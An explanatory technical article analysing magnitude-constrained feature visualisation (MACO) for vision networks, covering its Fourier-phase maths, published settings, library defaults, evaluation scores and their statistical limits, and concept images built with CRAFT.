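Fel and colleagues do not explain in detail what their constraint fixes, but it follows from standard properties of the Fourier transform. For one colour channel of N by N pixels, with N even, let r[u, v] be the prescribed magnitudes.

The coefficient at frequency zero is the sum of all the pixels, so r[0, 0]/N² is the size of the mean, and only its sign remains open. Parseval's theorem then gives the total energy, meaning the sum of the squared pixel values:

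Σ x[m, n]² = (1/N²) · Σ r[u, v]²

Fixing the mean and the energy also fixes the standard deviation of the pixel values, so every image that satisfies the constraint has the same overall contrast.

The Wiener–Khinchin theorem extends this to the circular autocorrelation, which measures how closely the image matches a copy of itself moved by a pixels across and b pixels down:

R[a, b] = Σ x[m, n] · x[m + a, n + b] = (1/N²) · Σ r[u, v]² · cos(2π(ua + vb)/N)

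The autocorrelation R compares an image with a shifted copy of itself, which wraps around so that pixels leaving on the right return on the left. R does not depend on phase, so it is the same for every permitted image. The squared differences between horizontal neighbours add up to 2(R[0, 0] − R[1, 0]), so a smoothness penalty based on squared differences would have the same value for every permitted image and could not influence the optimiser.

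There are fewer free phases than coefficients because the pixels are real numbers. The coefficient at (−u, −v) must be the complex conjugate of the one at (u, v), so its phase is not a separate choice. Four of the N² coefficients are their own partners: the mean, and the waves at the highest frequency horizontally, vertically and in both directions together. These four must be real, so each can only be positive or negative. The other N² − 4 form pairs with one free phase each, which leaves N²/2 − 2 phases and four signs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 25,086 free phases and four signs, compared with 50,176 pixel values.

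A one-dimensional signal with four samples makes the constraint easy to check by hand. The signal (1, 0, 0, 0) has all four magnitudes equal to 1. Its mean and its highest frequency have only signs, and the two remaining coefficients form a pair, so there is one free phase, θ. Keeping both signs positive gives

x = ((1 + cos θ)/2, −(sin θ)/2, (1 − cos θ)/2, (sin θ)/2)

At θ = 0 this is the original signal, and at 180 degrees it is (0, 0, 1, 0), the same spike moved two places along. At 90 degrees it is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with its energy spread equally over all four samples. The sum and energy are still 1, and the autocorrelation is still 1 for no shift and 0 for every other shift. The constraint therefore allows both the single spike and the spread-out signal.

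### Does the constraint produce natural images?

A fixed magnitude does not guarantee a natural-looking image, so Fel and colleagues' description of it as a way to ensure that their images "lie in the space of natural images" is wrong if taken literally. If every phase is chosen at random, the result satisfies the constraint exactly but looks like cloudy noise, with broad patches of light and dark, finer mottling, and no edges or objects. The vision study *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* used small images of this sort, made by giving natural images the phases of random pixels. The opposite combination, natural phases with random magnitudes, largely preserved the edges.

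Most choices of phase produce such noise, because an edge needs many waves to line up at the same place, and random phases almost never do this. The constraint is even looser for colour images. Fixing the magnitudes of the red, green and blue channels separately does not make features line up across the channels, unless the method constrains colour in some other way.

Hardly any real photograph satisfies the constraint, though, because each photograph's magnitudes differ from the average. The constraint would exclude both of the earlier scenes with unusual spectral slopes. Fel and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that the image is plausible "in the frequency domain" at every step, which is accurate if it means plausible on average.

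Anything else that makes a MACO image look natural has to come from the network's gradient, the augmentations or the starting point. The constraint limits the amount of fine detail, but the optimiser can still arrange that detail into patterns that only a network responds to. A rough calculation suggests that there is enough fine detail for this. If magnitudes are exactly inversely proportional to frequency in an image 224 pixels wide, waves above 56 cycles per image account for about 15 per cent of the variance. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 levels out of 255, the standard deviation of these fine waves is about 20 levels, whereas adversarial alterations of only a few levels can work.

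### Images that the constraint excludes

Pure stripes are the clearest example of an image that MACO cannot produce. A smooth pattern of ten vertical stripes has all its variance in a single pair of coefficients. Under the same assumption about magnitudes, that pair gets only about 0.06 per cent of the variance, and even the broadest horizontal wave gets only about 6 per cent. The rest goes to other frequencies and orientations, whatever the phases are. MACO also cannot produce checkerboards, brick walls or any other pattern that repeats regularly across the whole picture. The autocorrelation of such a pattern has a peak wherever a shifted copy lines up with the original, but averaging over many photographs smooths these peaks away.

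A small patch of stripes fits a fixed magnitude more easily than stripes across the whole image, because its energy is spread over a range of neighbouring frequencies. The image can therefore contain a zebra, but it cannot be filled with regular zebra stripes. This matters most for channel visualisations, which contain repeated patterns. MACO can still show the copies, but it has to make them irregular or add something else between them.

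The constraint also excludes a small object on a completely blank background. Suppose the object fits into a square less than half as wide as the picture. Once a copy of the picture has been shifted by more than the width of that square, the object and its copy no longer overlap, so moving the copy slightly further doesn't change the autocorrelation. But the autocorrelation given by average natural magnitudes keeps changing with distance, because broad waves are strong in photographs. The background must therefore contain some variation, even if the network responds only to the object.

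It is possible to calculate how close MACO can get to such an image. Let Y be the Fourier transform of the image one would like to have. By Parseval's theorem, the nearest permitted image has the phases of Y, and its squared distance from the target is

(1/N²) · Σ (|Y[u, v]| − r[u, v])²

This nearest image combines a picture's own phases with average magnitudes, as Oppenheim and Lim did. For an ordinary photograph, the sum may be small enough to leave the content recognisable, as it was in their example. For pure stripes, the sum is large, with large contributions from nearly every frequency.

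The fixed magnitude also sets sharpness and contrast. Since a Gaussian blur leaves the phases unchanged, a sharp photograph and its blurred version have the same nearest permitted image. Oppenheim and Lim used this to restore a blurred picture by combining its phases with average magnitudes. MACO therefore cannot make an image that is blurred all over, although it can blur one part and sharpen another. Its images also have somewhat lower overall contrast than photographs, because the square of an average magnitude is smaller than the average of the squared magnitudes. If the coefficients varied between photographs as they do in random noise, the images would have about 21 per cent less energy than the photographs do on average, and differences in contrast between photographs would widen the gap.

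## How does magnitude-constrained optimisation make an image?

MACO builds an image from the same Fourier coefficients as the standard method, but it writes each coefficient in polar form, r · exp(iφ), and lets the optimiser change only φ. Fel and colleagues define the optimal phases as

φ* = arg max_φ E_τ∼T [ f(τ(F⁻¹(r ⊙ exp(iφ)))) ], where r = E_x∼D |F(x)|

and the finished image as x* = F⁻¹(r ⊙ exp(iφ*)). As before, f is the activation of the target and τ is a random augmentation. D is a collection of natural images. The standard method has F⁻¹(z ⊙ w) in the same place, and z can grow without limit. The factor exp(iφ) always has size 1, so however long the optimiser runs, it cannot make a wave stronger than r.

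### From random phases to a picture

The program first calculates r by taking the Fourier transform of each photograph and averaging the magnitudes at every frequency. Fel and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet. They need to calculate r only once, because it depends on the photographs and the image size but not on the network or the target.

The program then gives each wave a random phase and repeats a short loop:

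```
r ← average of |F(x)| over natural images
φ ← random phases
α ← 0
repeat 256 times:
    x ← F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))
    y ← several random crops of (x + noise), resized for the network
    s ← average of f over the crops in y
    g ← ∂s/∂x
    α ← α + |g|
    φ ← φ + optimiser step based on ∂s/∂φ
return F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)) and α
```

The noise and cropping affect only the copies that the network receives. To compute ∂s/∂φ, the program backpropagates through the network, the resizing and the cropping to the pixels of x, and then through the inverse Fourier transform to the phases. The array α becomes the transparency map, which masks the parts of the image that hardly affected the target.

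Pixels outside a crop receive no gradient from it, but they still change because each wave covers the whole image. Shifting a wave's phase to improve one corner also alters the opposite corner. To keep a change local, many phases have to shift together so that their effects add up in one place and cancel elsewhere. In pixel optimisation, a crop changes only the pixels it contains.

### Published settings

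For their automatic comparisons, Fel and colleagues used images 512 pixels wide. They added noise drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, and drew the size of each crop from a normal distribution, N(0.25, 0.1), so crops averaged 25 per cent of the image. The 0.1 is presumably a standard deviation, since a variance of 0.1 would make about a fifth of the sizes negative. They ran the optimiser NAdam, a variant of Adam with a different form of momentum, for 256 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. The 2017 recipe used ten times as many steps.

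The standard method received all ten transformations from Lucid, as did a third method that optimised pixels. MACO received only two, but they are strong. A single crop moves and magnifies the picture far more than the small shifts and changes of scale in the 2017 recipe. If the 25 per cent refers to width, an average crop is 128 pixels wide and can start anywhere along the remaining 384. MACO and the standard method therefore differ in their augmentations as well as their parametrisation, so comparing them cannot by itself show how much of any improvement comes from the fixed magnitude.

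Cropping also removes some fine detail. For a network with inputs 224 pixels wide, a 128-pixel crop must be enlarged 1.75 times, which stretches the finest wave in the image from a period of 2 pixels to 3.5 pixels. The network therefore receives almost nothing finer than this, even without the fixed magnitude. If the 25 per cent refers to area, however, the average crop is about 256 pixels wide and the program shrinks it slightly instead.

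Two public libraries, Xplique and Horama, offer MACO with other default settings. Xplique runs on TensorFlow, and DEEL's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* documents its version of MACO. Horama is smaller and began as the code for the MACO paper. PyPI's *Horama* describes MACO as the only method that the library officially reproduces.

| Setting | Published experiments | Xplique default | Horama default |
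|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Image width in pixels | 512 | 512 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise | uniform, −0.1 to 0.1 | standard deviation 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Crop size | 25% on average | falls from 50% to 5% | 20% to 25% |
| Crops per step | not stated | 32 | 6 |
| Range of pixel values | not stated | −1 to 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

These differences could noticeably affect the pictures. Horama's crops are 200 to 250 pixels wide, so they reach a 224-pixel network at nearly their original scale and keep most of their fine detail. Its noise is also weaker, at 2 per cent of the pixel range compared with 4 per cent in Xplique. In Xplique, the first crops cover half the width of the image and the last are about 26 pixels wide. The early steps can therefore arrange large shapes, while the late ones favour any small patch that activates the target on its own. This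 may encourage the repeated patterns that Fel and colleagues mention as a common problem in visualisations.

More crops per step make the gradient steadier but require more computation. Over a full run, the network processes 8,192 crops with Xplique's defaults and 6,000 with Horama's.

According to Fel and colleagues, the constraint removes the need for "hyperparameters such as λ or scaling factors", where λ is the weight of a penalty on unnatural images. MACO does remove the scaling factors. Horama's version of the standard method has a setting for how steeply these factors fall with frequency, which strongly affects the result, according to the library's PyPI page. But MACO's user still has to choose the noise, crops, learning rate and number of steps. The PyPI page also lists a penalty among MACO's settings, with a default value of 1.0 and no explanation, although the formula contains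 no penalty. Serre Lab's *Horama*, the library's GitHub page, lists the same defaults without the penalty, so the two pages seem to describe different versions.

### How the gradient turns a phase

The effect of the network's gradient on a single phase follows from the definition. Take a signal of M samples (for an image, M is the number of pixels). A coefficient r · exp(iφ) at frequency k, together with its mirror-image partner, adds this wave to the signal:

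(2r/M) · cos(2πkn/M + φ)

If φ increases slightly, sample n changes at the rate

∂x[n]/∂φ = −(2r/M) · sin(2πkn/M + φ)

Let g[n] = ∂f/∂x[n] be the gradient at sample n. By the chain rule, the gradient for the phase is the sum of g[n] · ∂x[n]/∂φ over all samples:

∂f/∂φ = −(2r/M) · Σ_n g[n] · sin(2πkn/M + φ)

This sum is closely related to the Fourier transform of g. Write the transform's value at frequency k as G = |G| · exp(iθ). Then Σ_n g[n] · exp(i(2πkn/M + φ)) equals |G| · exp(i(φ − θ)), and its imaginary part is the sum above. Therefore

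∂f/∂φ = (2/M) · r · |G| · sin(θ − φ)

The sine is positive when φ is less than 180 degrees behind θ, the phase of the same wave in the gradient, and negative when φ is less than 180 degrees ahead. Gradient ascent therefore moves φ towards θ by the shorter route. φ changes fastest when the two phases differ by 90 degrees. It stays still when they are equal or exactly opposite, but from the opposite position any small disturbance sends it back towards θ.

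We can check the formula on the four-sample signal from the previous section. If its free phase is φ, its third sample is (1 − cos φ)/2. When the target is the value of that sample, g = (0, 0, 1, 0), and its transform at the free frequency is −1, so |G| = 1 and θ = 180 degrees. With M = 4 and r = 1, the formula gives ½ · sin(180° − φ) = ½ · sin φ, which matches the derivative of (1 − cos φ)/2. Starting from 90 degrees, φ rises to 180 degrees, where the signal is a single spike on the third sample.

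In this example θ stays fixed because the target is a linear function of the signal. In a real network, g depends on the image, so θ changes whenever the phases change. The search can settle only at an image where each phase matches the phase of its gradient component, is exactly opposite to it, or has a gradient component of zero.

The same calculation shows what MACO discards. If r were free to change, its gradient would be

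∂f/∂r = (2/M) · |G| · cos(θ − φ)

This is largest when φ = θ. Once a wave has reached its best position, the quickest way to raise the activation is to make the wave stronger, which the standard method does. MACO does not use the part of the gradient that would change the wave's strength, so the wave stays as it is.

### What NAdam does to the weighting

With plain gradient ascent, the factor r would make the phases of low-frequency waves change faster than those of high-frequency waves. If r is inversely proportional to frequency, the phase gradient at 100 cycles per image is a hundredth of that at 1 cycle, for the same |G|. The search would then begin with the broad shapes, as in the standard method.

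NAdam largely removes this difference. Like Adam, it divides the recent average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that gradient. Since r is constant, it multiplies both quantities equally and cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same happens to any constant difference in |G| between frequencies. With a learning rate of 1.0, a phase with a steady gradient turns roughly one radian (57 degrees) per step, whatever its frequency. Half a turn takes about three steps, which may partly explain why 256 steps are enough. A phase turns more slowly if its gradient keeps changing sign from one set of crops to the next, because the average is then small compared with the typical size.

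*The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) used a similar correction when learning filters from photographs, because the gradients were much larger at low frequencies. Dividing them by the images' typical magnitude at each frequency made learning at least ten times as fast without affecting the final result. MACO's search, however, has many local maxima, so the weighting may also change which image it reaches.

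The fixed magnitude still determines how much each wave contributes to the picture. Turning the phase of a wave with magnitude r by an angle Δ changes the wave by an amount proportional to 2r · sin(Δ/2), which is never more than 2r. A wave with a hundredth of the magnitude therefore changes the pixels by a hundredth as much for the same turn. A weak but steady high-frequency gradient can move a fine wave into position but cannot increase its magnitude.

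A drawback of NAdam is that it adjusts a phase that hardly affects the target about as much as one that affects it strongly, provided that both have steady gradients. It will line up thousands of fine waves for very small gains in activation, which makes it easier to form the meaningless fine patterns that the fixed magnitude still allows.

### The transparency map

Even a successful visualisation contains material that is not needed to activate the target. MACO cannot avoid this because its fixed magnitudes keep every wave in the picture. The transparency map hides this material so that viewers do not try to interpret it.

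Fel and colleagues build the map from gradients that the program has to calculate anyway. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂φ = ∂f/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

so the program cannot find the gradient for the phases without first finding the gradient for the pixels, ∂f/∂x. They store this pixel gradient at each step and average it over the run. They compare the procedure to SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. In Xplique, according to DEEL, the map is the sum of the gradients' absolute values:

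α = Σ_t |∂f/∂x_t|

where x_t is the image at step t. Taking absolute values matters because the gradient at a pixel often changes sign during the run, and a plain average could then be close to zero even where the network was very sensitive.

The extra work is one addition per pixel value at each step. For a 512 × 512 colour image, this is 786,432 additions, whereas a ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion multiplications for one forward pass on a single crop. The program also needs memory for one more array the size of the image. Mordvintsev and colleagues had already introduced transparency to feature visualisation, but Fel and colleagues point out that the earlier approach needed additional programming and computing time.

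The way the program accumulates the map gives it some weaknesses. A gradient measures how strongly the target would react to a small change in a pixel, not how much that pixel contributes to the activation. The sum also gives the first steps, when the image is still noise, the same weight as the last, so a part of the picture can look important because it mattered early in the run.

Random cropping may also favour the centre. If each crop is a quarter as wide as the image and equally likely to lie anywhere inside it, a pixel in the centre falls within one crop in nine, while a pixel halfway up the image but only 5 per cent of the width from the left edge falls within one in 45. The central pixel would then have a value five times as high even if the network were equally sensitive everywhere. Dividing each pixel's value by the number of crops that contained it would correct for this.

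### Channels, reference images and concepts

Everything so far applies to any target. Changing the target changes f, and with it the pixel gradient g, but the rule for turning the phases stays the same. Write a(x) for the activations of the chosen layer. The main choices are:

| Target | What the optimiser maximises |
|---|---|
| Logit or single neuron | its activation, a_j(x) |
| Channel | the average of a_j(x) over all positions or tokens |
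| Reference image | the similarity between a(x) and a(x_ref) |
| Direction v | a(x) · v, or the cosine of the angle between a(x) and v |

DEEL recommends removing the softmax before maximising a class, so that the target is the class's logit. Xplique's version of MACO handles only one objective per run, unlike its standard Fourier optimiser.

The third target is known as feature inversion. Fel and colleagues gave a photograph to a ViT, recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer, and used MACO to find another image with similar activations. Details that differ between the two images should be ones that the network has discarded by that layer. However, some differences may come from MACO's constraint instead. The photograph's magnitudes differ from r, so MACO could not reproduce it exactly even if the layer preserved every detail. Using the photograph's own magnitudes would avoid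 this, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does so when it starts MACO from a real image.

Directions allow MACO to illustrate concepts, which in this context are patterns of activation that recur across many images. Fel and colleagues find them with a method called CRAFT. As Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, explains, the method begins with a table of activations A, which has one row per image and one column per neuron. It looks for two smaller tables, U and V, that approximately reproduce it:

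A ≈ U · Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the layer's activation space, and each row of U shows how much of every direction an image contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so an image's activations are built only by adding concepts together. This tends to separate an object into parts. For the llama class in a ResNet50, the concepts included the mouth, the fur and the eyes.

MACO then makes an image for each direction v. Fel and colleagues describe the objective as the "angle of superposition" between the activations a(x) and the direction, by which they presumably mean the cosine of that angle. Using the dot product a(x) · v instead can change the result. If v = (1, 0), activations of (10, 10) give a dot product of 10 but a cosine of only 0.71, because half of the squared activation lies in the other dimension. Activations of (5, 0) give a dot product of 5 and a cosine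 of 1. The cosine therefore favours an image that shows the concept alone, while the dot product favours a strong response even if other concepts come with it.

### Does the software keep the magnitudes fixed?

In the formula, the final pixels obey the constraint exactly, as long as the phases have the symmetry of a real image: φ[−u, −v] = −φ[u, v]. The published definition does not include this condition and gives every one of the W × H frequencies its own phase. A program that followed it literally would produce complex pixel values. If it kept only their real parts, a pair of partners with phases φ₁ and φ₂ would produce a wave with magnitude

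r · |cos((φ₁ + φ₂)/2)|

The optimiser could then choose any magnitude between zero and r, although still none above r.

Programs usually avoid this by using a version of the inverse transform for real images, which needs only about half of the coefficients. For an image 224 pixels wide, it takes 25,312 coefficients, although only 25,090 phases and signs are independent. There are 222 extra because two columns of the array contain both partners of each pair. Magnitudes can fall below r for these 222 pairs and for the four coefficients without a partner, less than 1 per cent of the waves.

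Steps after the inverse transform could have a larger effect. In both libraries, the user specifies the range of pixel values that the network takes as input, but the inverse transform can produce values outside that range. With random phases, the pixel values follow a bell curve. If their mean is 115 and their standard deviation is 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, about one pixel in 75 falls outside the scale. DEEL and PyPI do not describe how the software handles these pixels. Xplique is based on Lucid, which transforms the colours and squeezes the pixels into range, so Xplique's version of MACO may well include similar steps. The documentation alone therefore does not guarantee that the final image has the magnitudes r.

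The form of such steps determines how much they would break the constraint. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would do little harm, because every permitted image has the same standard deviation in a given colour channel. The division therefore scales all magnitudes in that channel by the same constant.

A colour transform mixes the three channels, so the magnitudes in the final red, green and blue channels depend on the phases. For example, adding waves of equal magnitude r from two channels can give any magnitude from 0 to 2r, depending on how closely their crests align. The optimiser therefore regains some control over the final magnitudes, but it cannot strengthen a wave without limit because the magnitudes before mixing are fixed.

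A sigmoid, the S-shaped function often used to squeeze pixel values into range, creates new frequencies. If a pure wave swings between −1 and 1, the sigmoid adds a wave three times as fine and about 2 per cent as strong. If the original swings between −3 and 3, the added wave is about 12 per cent as strong. High-contrast images would therefore gain some fine detail that r does not include, although far less than an optimiser can build up when the magnitudes are free. Clipping pixel values would have a similar effect. A user can measure the total departure from r by comparing it with the Fourier magnitudes of a finished image, allowing for any overall change of scale.

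## What do phase-only images recover on deep networks?

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on FlexiViT, a standard ViT and a ResNetV2. For each network, they made 500 images per method, each maximising the logit of one ImageNet class, and scored them with three automatic measures. MACO did better than the standard method on all three measures for all three networks, but its advantage varied greatly between measures. Another experiment on FlexiViT suggests that fixing the magnitude achieves little without the right augmentations.

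The comparison left out methods that use a trained image generator, because a generator makes realistic pictures and would score well for that reason alone. MACO has a weaker form of the same advantage, because it takes its magnitudes from ImageNet photographs and two of the three measures give higher scores to images that resemble ImageNet photographs.

### Three ways to score a class image

The plausibility score is the distance between a synthetic image's activations in the intermediate layers of the network under study and those of the nearest photograph of the same class, so lower scores are better. Its scale depends on how many activations a network has and how large they are, so scores are comparable between methods on the same network but not between networks.

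The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole collections of images. A separate classifier, Inception v3, turns each image into a list of numbers, usually 2,048 of them. The program calculates the mean and covariance of these lists for each collection, and then

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(A^½ B A^½)^½)

μ and A are the mean and covariance for the synthetic images, ν and B are those for the photographs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image were described by a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower score is again better. Fel and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet's validation set and cropped their synthetic images from 512 × 512 pixels to the central 299 × 299, about a third of the area.

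| Measure and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, standard method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, pixel optimisation | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| FID, standard method | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| FID, pixel optimisation | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

The transfer score is the percentage of images that each of six other classifiers assigned to the intended class. The next table gives these percentages, with MACO first and the standard method second.

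| Classifier | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Average | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

MACO reduces the plausibility distance by 19 to 40 per cent and more than doubles the average transfer score on two of the networks. It lowers FID by only 8 per cent on FlexiViT, 6 per cent on the ViT and 2 per cent on ResNetV2. Which network MACO suits best also depends on whether the images are judged by FID or transfer. The ResNetV2 images have the highest FID of the three sets, but the other classifiers recognise them most often.

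A high transfer score means that an image contains something other classifiers also associate with the class, which is good evidence that the image is not a pattern only one network responds to. But if a network relied on an unusual cue, an accurate picture of that cue would transfer badly. Fel and colleagues raise a similar problem with all their measures, because an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and it would then score worse. All six classifiers are also convolutional, so the scores are weak evidence of whether other transformers would recognise the images.

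The transfer scores don't show how MACO helps. The standard method may produce the right shapes but cover them with fine noise, which interferes with other classifiers. A simple control would keep the phases of the standard method's finished images, replace their magnitudes with the average for natural images, and score them again. If they scored as well as MACO's images, the benefit would come from cleaning up the spectrum rather than from a better search.

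### What 500 images can establish

For transfer, 500 images are enough to distinguish the methods. A percentage near 50 then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the smallest gap between the methods, 11 points on the ViT, is more than three times the standard error of the difference. The plausibility gaps are also large, but Fel and colleagues give only averages, which are not enough to calculate the uncertainty of those gaps.

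FID is much less reliable with so few images, because it needs an estimate of the whole covariance matrix. A set of 500 points varies in at most 499 directions, so the estimated covariance is zero in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 directions. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) quotes the original FID developers' advice to use more than 2,048 samples.

Having too few images usually makes the score too high. If the 2,048 numbers were independent, each with a variance of 1, and the synthetic images had the same distribution as the photographs, the true FID would be zero. Yet even with the photographs' distribution known, an estimate from 500 synthetic images would be about 2,100, and one from 50,000 would be about 21. These figures show how quickly the error grows as the number of images falls, but they do not give its size in MACO's scores, because real Inception features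 are correlated and differ in variance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for bell-shaped distributions the worst-case error of this kind is proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images.

Using 500 images for every method does not make the comparison fair. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the error in FID also depends on which generator made the images. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators with the same architecture, and which one had the better FID changed with the number of images. Chen and colleagues cite an artificial example in which even 50,000 samples consistently gave the wrong order.

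The gap of 5.5 points on ResNetV2 is therefore too small to support a conclusion. The gaps of 16 and 20 points on the transformers are more suggestive, but pixel optimisation also beats the standard method on FlexiViT by 3 points, which few people would take as a sign of better images. All the scores are high in absolute terms. Chong and Forsyth measured 9.94 for BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, with 50,000 images. Part of the difference must come from the smaller sample, but a score above 230 gives little reason to think the images look natural.

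Fel and colleagues describe this FID as a comparison with photographs of the same class, but FID requires a covariance, which a single image does not have. With about one image per class, they must have pooled the classes. The result then reflects differences between classes and cannot show whether MACO makes varied images of any one class. A later comparison in *VITAL* (2025) used three random starts for each of the 1,000 classes.

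### Augmentations or the fixed magnitude?

Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT to find out which mattered. They also ran the standard method with and without its augmentations. Each indented row below has one more component removed than the row above it.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| – no transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
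| – no cropping either | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| – no noise either | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Standard method, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| – no augmentations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The rows without augmentations best isolate the effect of fixing the magnitude. In those rows, MACO's plausibility distance is 4 per cent lower than the standard method's, but its FID is 12 points higher. The logits are close, at 11.7 and 12.4. On its own, the constraint hardly improves the images by these measures. This fits the earlier calculation that an image with a natural spectrum can still contain enough fine detail to fool a network.

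Cropping has the largest effect. Without it, FID rises by 91 points and plausibility by 62. Removing the noise as well adds another 25 and 27. (The published table puts minus signs before both FID changes, although the scores go up.) The experiment measures the effect of noise only without cropping, so noise might contribute less, or more, when cropping is present.

MACO gains more from its augmentations than the standard method gains from its own. Together, cropping and noise lower MACO's FID by 116 points, while the ten transformations from Lucid lower the standard method's by 54. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the standard method benefits less from augmentation. But the two methods received different augmentations, as the FID scores show when they are set out by type:

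| | No augmentation | Ten Lucid transformations | Cropping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 312.5 | 259.0 | no result |
| MACO | 324.5 | no result | 208.1 |

Two explanations fit these four numbers. The fixed magnitude and cropping may each do little without the other. Or cropping and noise may be better augmentations than Lucid's ten, and would help the standard method just as much. The second is plausible because MACO's crops change the image far more than Lucid's transformations do and may also remove some fine detail. Running the standard method with MACO's crops and noise would show which explanation is right.

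The logits are consistent with this. The standard method can produce any spectrum, including MACO's, so its best possible logit should be at least as high. Without augmentations, it reaches a slightly higher logit than MACO. With augmentations, however, MACO reaches 5.12 and the standard method only 3.22. This difference must come from the augmentations or from how well the optimiser searched. If the standard method also ran for only 256 steps, it may have stopped too early.

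If the other 999 logits were all zero, a logit of 3.22 would give the class a probability of 2 per cent, 5.12 would give 14 per cent, and 11.7 would give 99 per cent. The other logits are certainly not all zero, and the experiment includes no logits for photographs, so it is hard to say whether 5.12 is a strong response. Fel and colleagues describe a trade-off between plausible images and high logits.

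They also conclude that the transparency map makes no significant difference to the scores. That is true of FID and the logit, but removing the map worsened plausibility by 46 points, more than removing the noise did. The map only hides parts of a finished image, so the fairest comparison of the two searches is between MACO without the map and the complete standard method. MACO is still ahead, by 55 points on plausibility and 51 on FID.

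These scores do not match the main comparison on the same network, where MACO had a plausibility distance of 1473 and the standard method 1815. Both are more than two and a half times the values in this experiment, which may be because the plausibility measure used different layers. The FIDs are harder to explain. MACO's is 20 points lower here and the standard method's is 9 points higher, but a change in the number of images would normally move both in the same direction. If scores for the same method and network can differ this much, a gap of 5.5 points on ResNetV2 is even less meaningful.

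The experiment covers only FlexiViT. MACO's largest gain in transfer was on ResNetV2, and the fixed magnitude may contribute more there, but this is a guess because nobody has published the equivalent table for a ResNet.

### Intermediate layers, inversion and colour

The three measures apply only to class logits, because they need a correct class for each image. For everything else MACO visualises, the evidence consists of selected examples.

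Fel and colleagues present logit images for all three kinds of network, and images for individual channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT. On a ResNet50, they compared nine classes side by side. They describe MACO's images as much sharper, with recognisable parts of the object, and the standard method's as overexposed and mostly texture. They also found that the images became more abstract as the networks became more complex. These are their own judgements, and unlike Ghiasi and colleagues, they did not check the channel images against photographs.

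MACO feature inversions from a ViT's second-to-last layer keep the subject of the photograph but change its details. Inverting an early layer as well would make these results easier to interpret. An early layer discards little information, so any large difference between its inversion and the photograph would have to come from MACO's constraint or its search. Only the additional differences at the second-to-last layer would then be evidence about the ViT.

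"Phantom objects" appeared in some images of the ViT, which Fel and colleagues took as a sign that the network ignores hue. They attribute this to training, since many training recipes change the colours of photographs at random. A network trained that way could well learn to accept a bird in any colour.

However, the images alone are weak evidence that the ViT is insensitive to hue. The constraint does not align the colour channels, so an object could appear in one place in the red channel and another in the green, which might also look like a coloured phantom. An easy, direct test is to rotate the hues of ordinary photographs and measure how much the class logit changes. If the logit barely changes, the ViT is indeed insensitive to hue.

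### Concepts for 1,000 classes

The largest published collection of MACO images is the LENS Project website, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes for one ResNet50. Each class has a page showing its ten most important concepts, each represented by a MACO image. In his thesis, Fel also introduces MACO as a way to visualise concepts, because a concept is a direction in activation space and has no appearance of its own.

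The concepts come from CRAFT, the factorisation method described earlier. According to *LENS Method*, the website applies it to the last layer before the logits, using the images that the network assigned to the class. This choice of layer makes importance easy to calculate. If w holds the weights of the class and b is a constant, the logit is

s = w · a + b ≈ Σ_j u_j (w · v_j) + b

where v_j is the direction of concept j and u_j is how much of it the image contains. Each concept adds its own term to the logit. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1, for example, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. The website averages these contributions over the images, so an importance of 30 per cent means that the concept supplies 30 per cent of the summed logits for the class.

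For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle. The LENS Project labels the handle a bias because it belongs to the cup, not the coffee. Findings like this make concept images useful, but MACO supplies only the images. The importance score comes from CRAFT and the class weights, and clicking on a MACO image brings up crops of real photographs that activate the same concept. Fel and colleagues added the crops to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to read an expected meaning into an ambiguous picture. The handle's share of the logit is a sum over existing photographs, so it doesn't show whether the network needs the handle. Testing that would mean covering the handles and checking what the network predicts.

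### Sparse-autoencoder features

More recent work often finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ z · D

The rows of D are the directions, and the entries of z are their weights, most of which are zero. Because the autoencoder computes z from the activations, feature visualisation can maximise any entry z_k as it would a neuron's activation.

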